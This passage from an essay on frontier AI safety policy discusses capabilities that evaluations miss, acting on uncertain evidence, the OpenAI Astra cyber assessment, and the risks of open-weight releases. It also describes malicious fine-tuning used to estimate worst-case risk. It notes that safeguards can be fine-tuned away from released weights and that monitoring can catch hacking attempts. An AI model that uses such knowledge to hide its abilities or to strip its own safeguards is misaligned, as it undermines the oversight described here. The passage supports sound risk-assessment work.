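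Some defences, such as the monitoring that OpenAI uses from training to public release, don't depend on finding the ability first. A monitor that looks for attempts to break into computers can work even if the developer didn't know the model could do this. Monitoring is less useful for an ability that nobody thought to look for.

### Acting on doubt

A developer can also allow for missed abilities by requiring extra protection unless it can show that a model is safely below a dangerous level. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had reached such a level if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected that it might spend a long period unable either to show that a model was close to the threshold or to rule it out. Under such a rule, weak evidence leads to more protection, which is appropriate when the size of the elicitation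 gap is unknown.

OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, reports that further evaluations led OpenAI to conclude that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI had treated its earlier doubt as a warning, it gained 25 days to prepare.

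The warning only helps if the developer acts on it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay its models only in certain situations, for example if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It argues that if only careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but under the new version a result inside a buffer no longer commits Anthropic to a particular response.

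### Models that nobody can withdraw

If somebody finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, its developer has several options. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentions blocking some responses, making monitoring more sensitive, switching to a weaker model for certain subjects and, as a last resort, withdrawing the model until better protections are ready. None of these works once people have downloaded the weights. The policy also notes that a model with released weights might be unable to pass the required safeguard tests, because users can fine-tune the safeguards away.

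The buffer for an open-weight model therefore has to cover every discovery made until defenders are ready for the ability, not just those made before the next test. In the formula, the number of months this takes replaces t + d. If it takes two years, the buffer in the earlier example grows from 6.5 months to 15 (3 + 0.5 × 24). Adding a ten-month discovery brings it to 25. Because the developer has no lasting protections for an open-weight model, it has to use this buffer to decide whether to release the weights, rather than when to start protections.

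Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights calls for a new assessment, in which testers should fine-tune the model themselves. OpenAI did this before it released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe trying to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges in a programming environment.

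The resulting model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its framework in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is a much better estimate of the worst case than prompting alone would give. In many experiments, fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities that prompts miss, and few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at reinforcement learning. But the estimate covers only the methods of mid-2025. GPT-OSS-120b's ability to analyse the OpenBSD bug wasn't discovered until eight months after the release, though finding it took no special method. The comparison with o3 also leaves the margin unclear, because "below High" doesn't show how many months of progress separated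 o3 from that level.

Later discoveries are less likely to overturn the comparison with other open models. A new method would probably improve those models too, so GPT-OSS would still add little to what people could already download. However, the method would make all these models, including GPT-OSS, more dangerous at once, and no developer could reverse that.

A developer could make the buffer smaller by offering a model on its own servers for some months before releasing the weights. Users would find the abilities that are easy to elicit while the developer could still block those abilities. They would be much less likely to find abilities that require heavy fine-tuning, because few outsiders can train a closed model freely.
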